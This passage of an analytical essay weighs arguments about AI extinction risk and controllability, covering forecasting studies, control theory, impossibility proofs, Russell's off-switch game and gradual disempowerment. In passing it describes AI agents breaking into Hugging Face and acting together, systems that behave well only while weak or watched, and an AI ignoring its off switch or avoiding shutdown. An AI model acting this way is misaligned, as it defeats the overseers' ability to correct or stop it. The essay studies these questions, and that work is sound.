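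*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which is just as easy to make. Listing many alternative ways for something to happen can inflate the estimate of its probability. Suppose there are thirty independent routes to a disaster, each with a true probability of 0.1 per cent, or about 3 per cent in total. Someone who assigns each route 2 per cent, because they feel uneasy going lower, will arrive at a total of about 45 per cent.

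Ng suspects that people who worry about AI overestimate the risk in a simpler way. One of his reasons is Kahneman's remark about picturing tsunamis. He adds that someone asked about a catastrophe with a 0.0001 per cent chance is likely to give a higher number. He thinks this affects some AI scientists too, so he doesn't want policy to rest on the average of their opinions. The conjunction fallacy, which misled even professional analysts, makes his worry more credible. These biases could make an estimate too high, but nobody can show that a particular estimate is too high without already knowing roughly what the right answer is.

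### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a test, run in April and May 2023, of whether long, careful discussion would bring people who disagreed about AI risk closer together, as it might if one side were simply making a mistake. Of the 22 participants, eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by members of the wider effective altruism movement.

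Over eight weeks the participants read, held video calls and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
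| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Many participants said that the changes in their estimates had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported a similar result from an earlier tournament. After four months of discussion, with rewards for persuading others, both sides' estimates were about the same as at the start.

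The two groups agreed that AI would become extremely capable but disagreed about how quickly it would change who runs the world. The worried group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried group pointed to the large animals that died out after humans arrived on their continents. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and said they would respond more to demonstrations of dangerous abilities. One of the best questions the participants found was whether independent testers would report by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to close, on average, only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

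The medians can't represent experts in general, because there were so few participants and the organisers chose them for their disagreement. The failure to converge is more informative, since it makes it less likely that either side just hadn't heard the other's case. The sceptics' final figure is 12,000 times Ng's, although theirs covers existential catastrophe, which is a broader category than extinction. Many of the sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high.

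### Ten per cent from 241 language models

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He ran the queries on November 6 and repeated each one five times. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. Their median answer was 5 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of them answered between zero and 70 per cent.

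Similar answers from so many models are weaker confirmation than they might seem, because the models learned from much of the same text, which probably includes earlier surveys of experts. Their explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasts in 18 per cent of cases. Kauk therefore doubts that the answers are independent judgments, and warns that AI systems may give users the impression of a consensus that people haven't reached.

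More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7 per cent for a typical cheap model to 13.2 per cent for an expensive one. If price reflects ability, more capable models may give higher estimates, but Kauk can't tell whether this comes from a better understanding of the danger or just from different training text. He used a single English prompt, and other wording might change the answers. His results are good evidence of how chatbots will answer people who ask about extinction, but almost no evidence of whether it will happen.

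### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore all such figures. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for technology and politics. The third is personal judgment, and they call the resulting numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers".

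A forecaster's good record on other questions is also weak evidence that their estimate of extinction risk is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure which was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every very small risk and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety work or forecasting.

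Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to Ng's number as much as to Carlsmith's, since Ng has no past cases or tested theory to base it on either. Ng wants government agencies to estimate the probability of each step, while Narayanan and Kapoor would "cut the charade of quantification" and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they say these would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. That is a good question, although comparing two policies can be easier than calculating the risk under either.

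*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that numerical forecasts of AI progress show who is usually right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as test results or effects on jobs. A good record on those milestones doesn't make a forecaster reliable about extinction, because someone who predicts next year's AI correctly may still be wrong about whether people could survive a hostile system.

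CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests replacing the single probability with two numbers. Its example is a die with a star on at least one side and at most four. The *belief* that a star will come up is one in six, and its *plausibility* is four in six. For AI, the belief would reflect the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, and the plausibility would reflect how far the evidence fails to rule one out. Using both numbers would make it clearer how much of an estimate reflects ignorance. But if the belief were close to zero and the plausibility close to one, a government would still not know which number to use when deciding how much to spend on protection.

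## What control means, and when a system is safe without it

Ng's and Carlsmith's estimates differ most on whether anyone could stop a dangerous AI system once it existed. That is a question about control, a word people in this dispute use for at least four different abilities.

| Ability | Do people have it over an aircraft? | Do people have it over an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Determining everything it does (full control) | No. Gusts move it, and pilots make mistakes. | No. Developers cannot predict every action. |
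| Keeping it within safe limits (sufficient control) | Yes, on nearly every flight. | Often, but not when agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| Interrupting or correcting it | Yes. Pilots can switch off the autopilot, and regulators can ground a whole fleet. | Usually, because its developers can shut down the computers it runs on. |
| Deciding its goals | Yes. The airline chooses the destination. | Partly. Users set the task, but training may produce other goals. |

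STVP's *The Near Future of AI* (2024), a transcript of a talk Ng gave at Stanford in October 2023, quotes him as saying that "no one can control an airplane". He must mean full control, and aircraft suit his argument because pilots control them in every other sense. When he says that people control corporations and nation states, he must mean something looser, since nobody determines everything a corporation does. In an earlier Stanford lecture, according to a transcript on Readwise, he answered the worry that "we can't control AI" by talking about steering powerful entities, which concerns their goals, and having plenty of time to provide oversight, which concerns correction.

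Many of the people he is answering don't ask for full control either. Paul Christiano warned about losing the ability to correct or stop AI systems, and Malo Bourgon's warning was about who decides their goals. Turbulence is a poor analogy for both concerns, because it doesn't take the controls away from the pilot or change the plane's destination.

Some people argue that advanced AI is unsafe because nobody can fully control it, as Yampolskiy (2020) does in *On Controllability of AI*. Even if he is right that full control is impossible, control theory shows why it doesn't follow that AI is unsafe.

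### Controllable, stabilisable and safe

Control theory is the mathematics engineers use to design autopilots and thermostats. It describes a system by its *state*, a list of numbers such as an aircraft's height, speed and angle, and by equations for how those numbers change. The operator chooses an *input*, such as the rudder's position.

Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined a system as *controllable* if some input can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. This is the nearest exact equivalent of full control. A system is *stabilisable* if the operator can steady everything the input affects and everything else dies away by itself. A set of states is *invariant* if a system that starts inside it never leaves, and *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) calls such a set safe. Safety in this sense is less demanding than stability. As *Control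 Barrier Functions* (2019) explains, stability means driving a system to a particular point or set, while safety only means staying in the safe set.

A system with two variables shows the difference. The prime means "rate of change", and *u* is the input:

*x*′ = *x* + *u*

*y*′ = −*y*

If the operator does nothing, *x* grows without limit, because it grows faster the larger it gets. Setting *u* to −2*x* turns the equation into *x*′ = −*x*, so *x* shrinks towards zero instead. But neither *u* nor *x* appears in the equation for *y*, so nothing the operator does can affect *y*. If *y* starts at 1, no input can bring it to 2, so the system is not controllable.

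This does no harm, because *y* decays by itself. After five units of time it has fallen to *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent, of its starting value. The system is stabilisable even though nobody controls *y*.

If the second equation is instead *y*′ = 0.1*y*, the operator has exactly as much control as before, but after fifty units of time *y* is *e*⁵, or about 148, times its starting value, and no choice of *u* can slow its growth. A lack of control is therefore harmless when the uncontrolled part stays within bounds, but can be disastrous when it grows.

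Suppose the safe limits for both variables are −1 and 1. In the original system, with *u* set to −2*x*, both variables move inwards from the limits, so the safe set is invariant. In the altered system, *y* could start at 0.01 and still be below 0.08 after twenty units of time, and an operator who judged the system by its record would find nothing wrong. But *y* would pass 1 after about 46 units. If the instruments measured only *x*, the operator would have no warning of this. Engineers would say the system was not *observable*, because they couldn't work out its whole state from what they measured.

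Keeping a system within limits also leaves the operator a good deal of freedom. *Control Barrier Functions* describes a method using a function that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The input must stop that function from falling too quickly as the system nears the edge. For *x*, one rule allows any input between −1 − 2*x* and 1 − 2*x*. When *x* is 0, the operator may choose any input from −1 to 1. When *x* reaches 1, the input must be between −3 and −1, which holds *x* in place or pushes it back. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a system that starts in a relaxed version of the safe set stays there despite outside disturbances, such as gusts.

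Real inputs have limits too, since a rudder turns only so far. If *u* has to stay between −1 and 1, the operator can bring *x* back from 0.9 but not from 1.1, where *x* keeps growing even when *u* is −1. Similarly, people might be able to correct an AI system that had slightly exceeded its limits but not one that had already acquired money, computers and allies.

### Where an agent differs from an equation

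An AI agent that plans can learn what its overseers look for and behave differently when it expects them to be watching, whereas the equation for *y* stays the same whatever the operator is trying to do.

Engineers can allow for an opponent by designing for the worst disturbance within some bound, but they have to know the bound. Nobody knows it for an agent that can find new tools, copy itself or persuade people to help, since each of these increases what the agent can do. Nor can anyone write down the equations for such an agent, or a function that is positive whenever people are safe.

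The control engineer Edwin Chong, whom Yampolskiy quotes, is more hopeful. He describes the problem with AI as one of "controlling controllers" and thinks it is not so different, in principle, from the problems in control textbooks. He may be right in principle, but autopilot designers start with measurements of how the wing behaves, and there are no comparable measurements of the goals an AI system will have when it is much more capable. The example with *x* and *y* is still useful because it shows that we should ask whether the part of an AI system that nobody controls will stay small or grow.

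### Yampolskiy's case against control

Yampolskiy asks how people can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He distinguishes four main types of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
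- Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because it thinks exercise would do them good.

He also mentions a hybrid, in which person and machine merge, but expects the human part to become a bottleneck that eventually drops out. His argument about the other four goes as follows:

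1. A system under explicit control obeys every order. If someone orders it to "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying, so no system can obey every order.
2. Under delegated control, the system decides what is good for people. They are then not in control, and they are not safe either, because its values will differ from theirs.
3. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes, and each gives up some safety for control or some control for safety.
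4. Therefore no type of control can guarantee both complete safety and complete control.

The paradox in the first premise is real but not very worrying. A lift that received the order "Disobey!" could stay where it was and hurt nobody. The paradox rules out full control, because obedience can't be perfect, but it doesn't show that a system will leave its safe limits or ignore a stop button.

The trade-off between safety and control is more serious. People give foolish and malicious orders, so a car that always obeys will sometimes kill someone. If the car overrules its passengers for their own good, they lose some control. Partial solutions to this familiar problem are common. For example, a train driver can't open the doors at full speed, but a passenger can still pull the emergency brake.

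Yampolskiy adds impossibility results from other fields, including some by the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect, because if it kept the error at zero it would have nothing to respond to. A thermostat has this flaw, since the room must get slightly too cold before the heating comes on, but the people in it are still comfortable.

Ashby's law of requisite variety is harder to dismiss. Roughly, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Suppose ten possible disturbances would each lead to a different outcome if the regulator always responded the same way. A regulator with five responses can reduce the ten outcomes to two at best. Two outcomes are fine if both are safe. But if an AI system could surprise its overseers in a million ways and they had only five responses, at least 200,000 outcomes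 would remain, and people would depend on nearly all of them being harmless. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model one. The law supports the weaker conclusion that people would have to restrict in advance what it could do, or build it so that its surprises were seldom dangerous.

He deliberately considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control simpler systems. That is true, but being unable to control the hardest case doesn't show that simpler systems can't be controlled. He accepts that people have complete control of a program that plays noughts and crosses, and today's AI agents lie between that program and the superintelligence he fears.

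He also concedes that developers could trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial and carry only a limited risk. This is close to the modest reading of Ng's argument. The two men differ here mostly because Yampolskiy also claims that anything less than perfect safety is too little when humanity's existence is at stake, which is a claim about acceptable risk.

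### A proof about all possible programs

Some computer scientists claim to have proved that control is impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no single method can tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply his result to AI:

1. Suppose there were a checker that could always tell whether running a program would harm people.
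2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. Turing showed that no method can do this for every T, so the checker cannot exist.

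They define containing an AI system as blocking it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm someone and letting it run otherwise. This would require the impossible checker, so they conclude that nobody can guarantee total containment.

The proof is valid, but it shows only that no checker can give the right answer for every possible program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at the University of Cambridge, pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers care about particular programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

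One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples has since come to support this point. A *busy beaver* is the program of a given size, written for a very simple kind of computer, that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 programs of size five were still unsettled, and nobody knew whether the best candidate, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was the busy beaver. In 2024 a mostly amateur online group settled every remaining case and proved that it was. But the difficulty grows very quickly with size. At least one program of size six seems to be beyond current mathematical methods, and an AI system is vastly larger than that.

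A checker can also be useful without always being right. It could approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including many harmless ones. Turing's result doesn't rule this out, because the checker doesn't have to determine whether a rejected program is dangerous. People would, however, have to do without some safe and valuable systems.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar proposal. It accepts that nobody can test an arbitrary AI system for alignment, and proposes building systems from parts already proved safe, joined in ways that keep them safe. A system is easier to check if it always stops. A single pass through an ordinary neural network does stop, because it involves a fixed amount of calculation, so developers could in principle check the output for every possible input. In practice there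 are too many inputs to check. An input of just 300 bits, less than a line of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A second program judges each output as the system produces it and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default, so the system releases only outputs that the judge accepts, whatever the network does. Agents make this harder because they run the network in a loop that may never end. Judging single outputs also gives no guarantee about the whole sequence. A limit on the number of steps would make the agent stop, but someone would still have to write a judge that recognises harm, which Melo and colleagues say is the main practical difficulty.

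Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the idea of restricting programs, but argue that it cannot work for a superintelligence. To help with problems such as epidemics and poverty, they say, a superintelligence would have to be able to run any program and take the state of the whole world as input. CSER replies that developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people usually do things for reasons that others can follow. CSER's argument seems stronger, though CSER admits that complex programs can still have unforeseen consequences, which it calls a great potential source of risk.

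The theorem also applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues say nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use smartphones every day. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but say computability theory cannot settle this. Their best case is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. A system with a small enough error rate could be safe by any standard that allows some risk, so their proof doesn't refute Ng.

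In a news report by Yuan (2021), Manuel Alfonseca said that AI as capable as a human being would raise the question "Is it possible to control a human being in all circumstances?" It isn't, but societies manage because one person can usually do only limited damage and others can step in. Alfonseca also said that if such AI never arrives, the theorem will be just a theoretical exercise.

### Good values or a working off switch

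People could also be safe from an AI system they didn't control if it had the right goals. A patient under anaesthetic has no control over the surgeon but survives because the surgeon is skilled and wants the operation to succeed.

Researchers divide methods for making AI safe into two groups. *Capability control* limits what a system can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet or shutting it down automatically if it acts suspiciously. *Motivational control* shapes its goals. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best temporary for a superintelligence, which might find a way round any barrier. If motivational control works, the system resembles the one in which *y* dies away, and nobody needs to restrain it.

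It is hard to tell whether this has worked. A value of 0.01 doesn't show whether *y* is about to shrink or grow. Similarly, a friendly AI system looks much like one that is friendly only while it is weak. The patient has better evidence about the surgeon, because surgeons have a long record, other doctors can judge their work, and the hospital can dismiss them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, wants an AI's good values to preserve human control. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he describes the problem as ensuring that systems of any intelligence "remain strictly under human control". In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

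The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off, as Russell and his colleagues showed in 2017 with a simple game. Suppose a robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows whether the plan is good, waiting for the owner to decide is worth 6 on average, because the owner will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. A robot that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing by waiting.

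But owners make mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than going ahead only if *e* is below 40 per cent. With equal stakes, the robot should defer only while its owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. A system much more capable than people might eventually judge itself less likely to be wrong than they are, and it would then no longer have this reason to leave the off switch alone. If it was confident but mistaken, it would ignore the switch when people most needed it to work.

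Russell thinks the problem is "feasible but not easy". He points out that machines can learn from a vast written and filmed record of human behaviour, and that companies have a strong incentive to get this right, since one domestic robot that cooked the family cat for dinner could ruin the whole industry. That incentive applies to failures customers can see, but it is weaker when a system behaves well only until it no longer has to.

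These doubts are a reason to keep a means of control that works even if the system's values are wrong. In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) use "controllability" in a different sense from Kalman's. They call an AI system controllable if it can reliably yield to explicit signals that stop, override, redirect or constrain it while it is running, and work normally when there are no such signals. They argue that alignment is necessary but not sufficient, because a system that is safe on average may still not stop when ordered to.

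Giving a system good goals and an off switch is safer than relying on either alone. But if the goals turn out to be bad, the switch is also more likely to fail, because the system may have a reason to disable it. The switch is most valuable if developers build and test it assuming the system will try to get around it.

An off switch also doesn't help if the owner doesn't want to use it. A perfectly obedient AI system would help a terrorist as readily as a doctor. Yampolskiy also repeats an argument that anyone who gets a copy of a safe program can remove its safeguards and distribute the result. Keeping AI within safe limits therefore depends partly on controlling the people, companies and governments that run it.

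## Corporations and states as powerful things that people control

Andrew Ng says that people have plenty of experience controlling things far more powerful than any one person, such as corporations and nation states. He is right that greater power does not necessarily mean a loss of control, and one example is enough to show this. A bank has far more money and lawyers than any of its customers, yet a court can order it to repay one of them.

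The examples are less useful for predicting what will happen with AI. They would support a prediction only if whatever keeps banks and governments in check also worked on AI systems, and Ng does not say what that is.

### What keeps them in check

People control corporations partly through law. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, describes a corporation as an artificial legal entity that a state creates. The state can also fine it, split it up or dissolve it. Kuipers regards corporations as intelligent agents that already share the world with people, and he thinks the risk of an AI takeover is very small.

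Legal penalties also apply to the people inside a company. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that a chief executive may be punished personally, however much a crime would have earned the company. This matters because written rules always have gaps. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who compares investors to AI programmers because neither can specify a rule for every situation. Employees fill the gaps with their own judgement, and some refuse to do things that nobody thought to forbid.

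Customers can switch to a competitor, and voters can remove a government. Large organisations also decide slowly, through meetings and memos that somebody may leak, so outsiders often have time to object.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions' need for people may be the most important check on them, though nobody designed it. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey him.

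Kulveit and colleagues cite oil states as evidence. A government funded by oil has less need to tax its citizens or listen to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Established institutions may therefore survive when a government depends less on its citizens, though Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

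### When control failed

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of merchants with a royal charter to trade in Asia. In 1765, after its army had defeated local rulers, it obtained the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. A famine struck Bengal a few years later. It killed an estimated one million to ten million people, yet the company collected more tax in 1771 than before the famine.

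Parliament intervened in 1773, when the company was close to bankruptcy and needed a loan. The people who could restrain the company were in London, and the Bengalis who had starved had neither votes nor shares. But most of the company's soldiers were Indian, and in 1857 many of them mutinied. Britain crushed the rebellion and ended company rule the following year. The company's dependence on local people eventually helped bring it down, after more than ninety years, but another foreign ruler took its place.

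A state that kills its own workforce weakens itself, but it can kill a great many people before it falls. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, took power in Cambodia in April 1975, emptied the cities and forced people to work in the fields. In less than four years, it killed between 1.5 and 2 million of roughly 8 million people through execution, hunger, disease and overwork, even though it needed them as farmers and soldiers. The regime fell in January 1979, when Vietnam invaded with the help of Cambodians who had fled its purges.

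"Controlled" therefore describes only the better cases in the record. Humanity could recover from the failures in Bengal and Cambodia because other people survived and could change the system. Ng could reply that he means only that no company or state has ever escaped control permanently. That is true, but it would still be true if a regime like the Khmer Rouge came to power in every generation.

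*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* adds that governments have built nuclear arsenals that many people think endanger humanity, and have apparently come close to using them many times. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, but according to the essay it is plausible, though not probable, that new technology could change this. Counting the absence of a final disaster as a success is also slightly misleading, because nobody would be around to study the record if one had happened.

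So the comparison with AI isn't necessarily reassuring. In *The Handover*, the political scientist David Runciman treats states and corporations as artificial agents that people began building centuries ago. They have made people richer, safer and healthier, but they could still destroy us.

### Bodies made of people

The researcher Katja Grace uses corporations to challenge the usual argument for extinction risk. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she rewrites that argument with corporations in place of AI systems. In outline:

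1. Corporations pursue goals, because doing so is profitable.
2. Goals such as maximising revenue differ from what people want, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right ones.
3. Corporations are far more capable than individuals, so they gradually gain power and resources.
4. Therefore corporations will take control of the future from people, with terrible results.

Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity, so Grace concludes that the argument about AI proves too much. She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, or are not clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. If so, she says, those differences need to be part of the argument.

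Arbital does mention corporations, which are much better than individuals at work that many people can share. No single engineer, for example, could design an airliner as good as Boeing's best. But in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could have played the board game Go only about as well as its strongest player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet. A corporation also thinks no faster than its staff. An AI system might think far faster, improve the methods it thinks with, and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

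Corporations are also unlikely to want everyone dead. Arbital points out that even tobacco companies consist of people who might balk at a plan that killed them too. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that a corporation's decisions ultimately trace back to human agents and shareholders. Courts can hold those people responsible when they use a company for fraud, but there may be no such person behind a decision that an AI system made for itself.

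These differences seriously weaken Ng's comparison because they remove several of the checks at once, but they don't show that AI will be uncontrollable. Arbital describes a system that could outthink all its rivals and wants to kill everyone, and Grace can fairly ask why anyone should expect developers to build one. But she can't cite corporations' good behaviour as evidence about systems that lack the features that made corporations manageable.

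### Whether AI systems would check one another

Companies and states restrain their rivals, and AI systems might do the same. Ng relied on this in his example for the Senate, in which a rogue system had to get past the other leading ones. If one of a thousand similarly capable systems turned against people, the other 999 could stop it, even if all thousand became a hundred times more capable. The most dangerous system Arbital describes needs a large lead over its competitors. It might get that lead by improving itself very quickly, but may never get it if progress is more even.

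This is a good reply, but it depends on the other systems being willing to help, and the agents that joined forces against Hugging Face are a reason to doubt that they would be.

Rivalry between powerful parties also doesn't necessarily protect weaker ones. The British and French trading companies fought each other in India for years, and the winner still took control of Bengal. In 1884 and 1885, European governments that distrusted one another met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, without including any African rulers. Competition among AI systems could keep the ones that didn't care about people in check if most of them did, but if none did, they might restrain one another and still gain at people's expense.

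### Losing control without a rebellion

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would keep control even if no AI system ever rebelled. They call the process *gradual disempowerment*, and their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and shopping, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
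3. If AI does that work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

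Each decision along the way could be sensible, and every AI system involved might be doing exactly what its owner asked. A company replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have done so and are now cheaper and faster. An army replaces soldiers because a rival army has. A government funded by taxes on AI companies then has less reason to educate its citizens, and if machines do the policing, there is no officer who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

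Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income, would make people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them.

People can lose power in a *relative* sense, in which they stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, or in an *absolute* sense, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A relative loss can turn into an absolute one. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 60. AI raises production to 1,000, but people still receive 60. They can buy as much as before of anything whose price has stayed the same. But if rents rise tenfold because AI companies want the land for data centres and power stations, people can afford only a tenth as much land.

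This gives Ng a possible route to extinction without a virus or a war. Kulveit and colleagues explain why necessities might become expensive, but they say much less about the last step, which is why governments would let everyone starve. Cambodia also shows that a state can need people and still treat them badly. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have done terrible things, but they argue that those institutions still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, a limit that AI could remove.

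### Everyone, or everyone but a few

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic step. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, people can tax those wages heavily. A few people would probably become enormously powerful, rather than everyone losing power. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask a truthful AI system whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on what to do.

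The essay therefore argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. Its guess is that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It adds that a slow process gives people time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

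This is a strong objection to the claim that *everyone* would lose power, but it gives little reassurance to people who own no shares in AI companies. It also assumes that ownership would continue to mean control. In an interview with Wilbin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, notes that kings who once owned everything became figureheads. A small group of people who formally owned a machine economy a thousand times the size of today's might find that nobody respected their property rights. Duvenaud does not think this is certain, because keeping people alive would cost very little. Several royal families that lost their power also still live in palaces, so his example is less bleak than it first seems.

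Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but in his view they ignore reactions that would slow the process, such as organised opposition. People have always argued over new technologies and changed how others used them. Jedlička does not conclude that AI will be safe, and he thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the expected arrival of very advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself.

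He is right that people would probably resist, and the scenario is less likely to unfold smoothly than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. They address why people wouldn't notice and stop it, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. That makes resistance harder but not impossible. But resistance often works because powerful people need those who are resisting. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, so opponents would have to win while human work was still needed.

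People could also come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep both the legal authority and the physical means to stop a system, yet be unable to use them because it has no other way of doing the work. They recommend independent backup systems, staff who keep their skills, and rehearsals of the switch from AI to the backup. A hospital could test whether it still controlled its AI systems by trying to work without them for a day.

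## Turbulence and safety margins, and whether AI is comparable

Ng is right that people don't control aeroplanes perfectly, by which he mostly means that pilots can't control the air around them. Airliners survive turbulence anyway because their shape corrects small disturbances, regulators make manufacturers build in extra strength, and crews avoid the worst weather. These precautions work because of certain facts about wind, so the comparison with AI holds only to the extent that similar facts are true of AI systems.

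### What a gust does to a wing

A wing produces lift because it meets the air at a slight angle, called the angle of attack. AOPA's *Operating within the envelope part 2* explains that an upward gust increases this angle and therefore the lift, much as pulling back on the controls would. The change in angle, in radians, is roughly the speed of the gust divided by the speed of the aircraft. If an airliner flying at 500 feet per second meets an upward gust of 25 feet per second, the angle grows by 25/500, or 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees. A wing that was at 6 degrees, measured from the angle at which it gives no lift, then produces about 50% more lift, and the structure has to carry the extra force. A downward gust reduces the lift, and a strong one can throw people without seat belts at the ceiling.

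The aircraft corrects part of the disturbance by itself, and the pilot or autopilot corrects the rest. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines stability in its handbook for pilots as an aircraft's inherent tendency to return to its original flight path after a disturbance. If a gust pushes the nose up, the tail also meets the air at a greater angle, and the extra lift there pushes the nose back down. Lacking control over this part of the motion is harmless, as it is with the variable that dies away whatever the operator does. This stability depends partly on how the aircraft is loaded, because one with too much weight at the back can stall and leave the pilot unable to get the nose down again.

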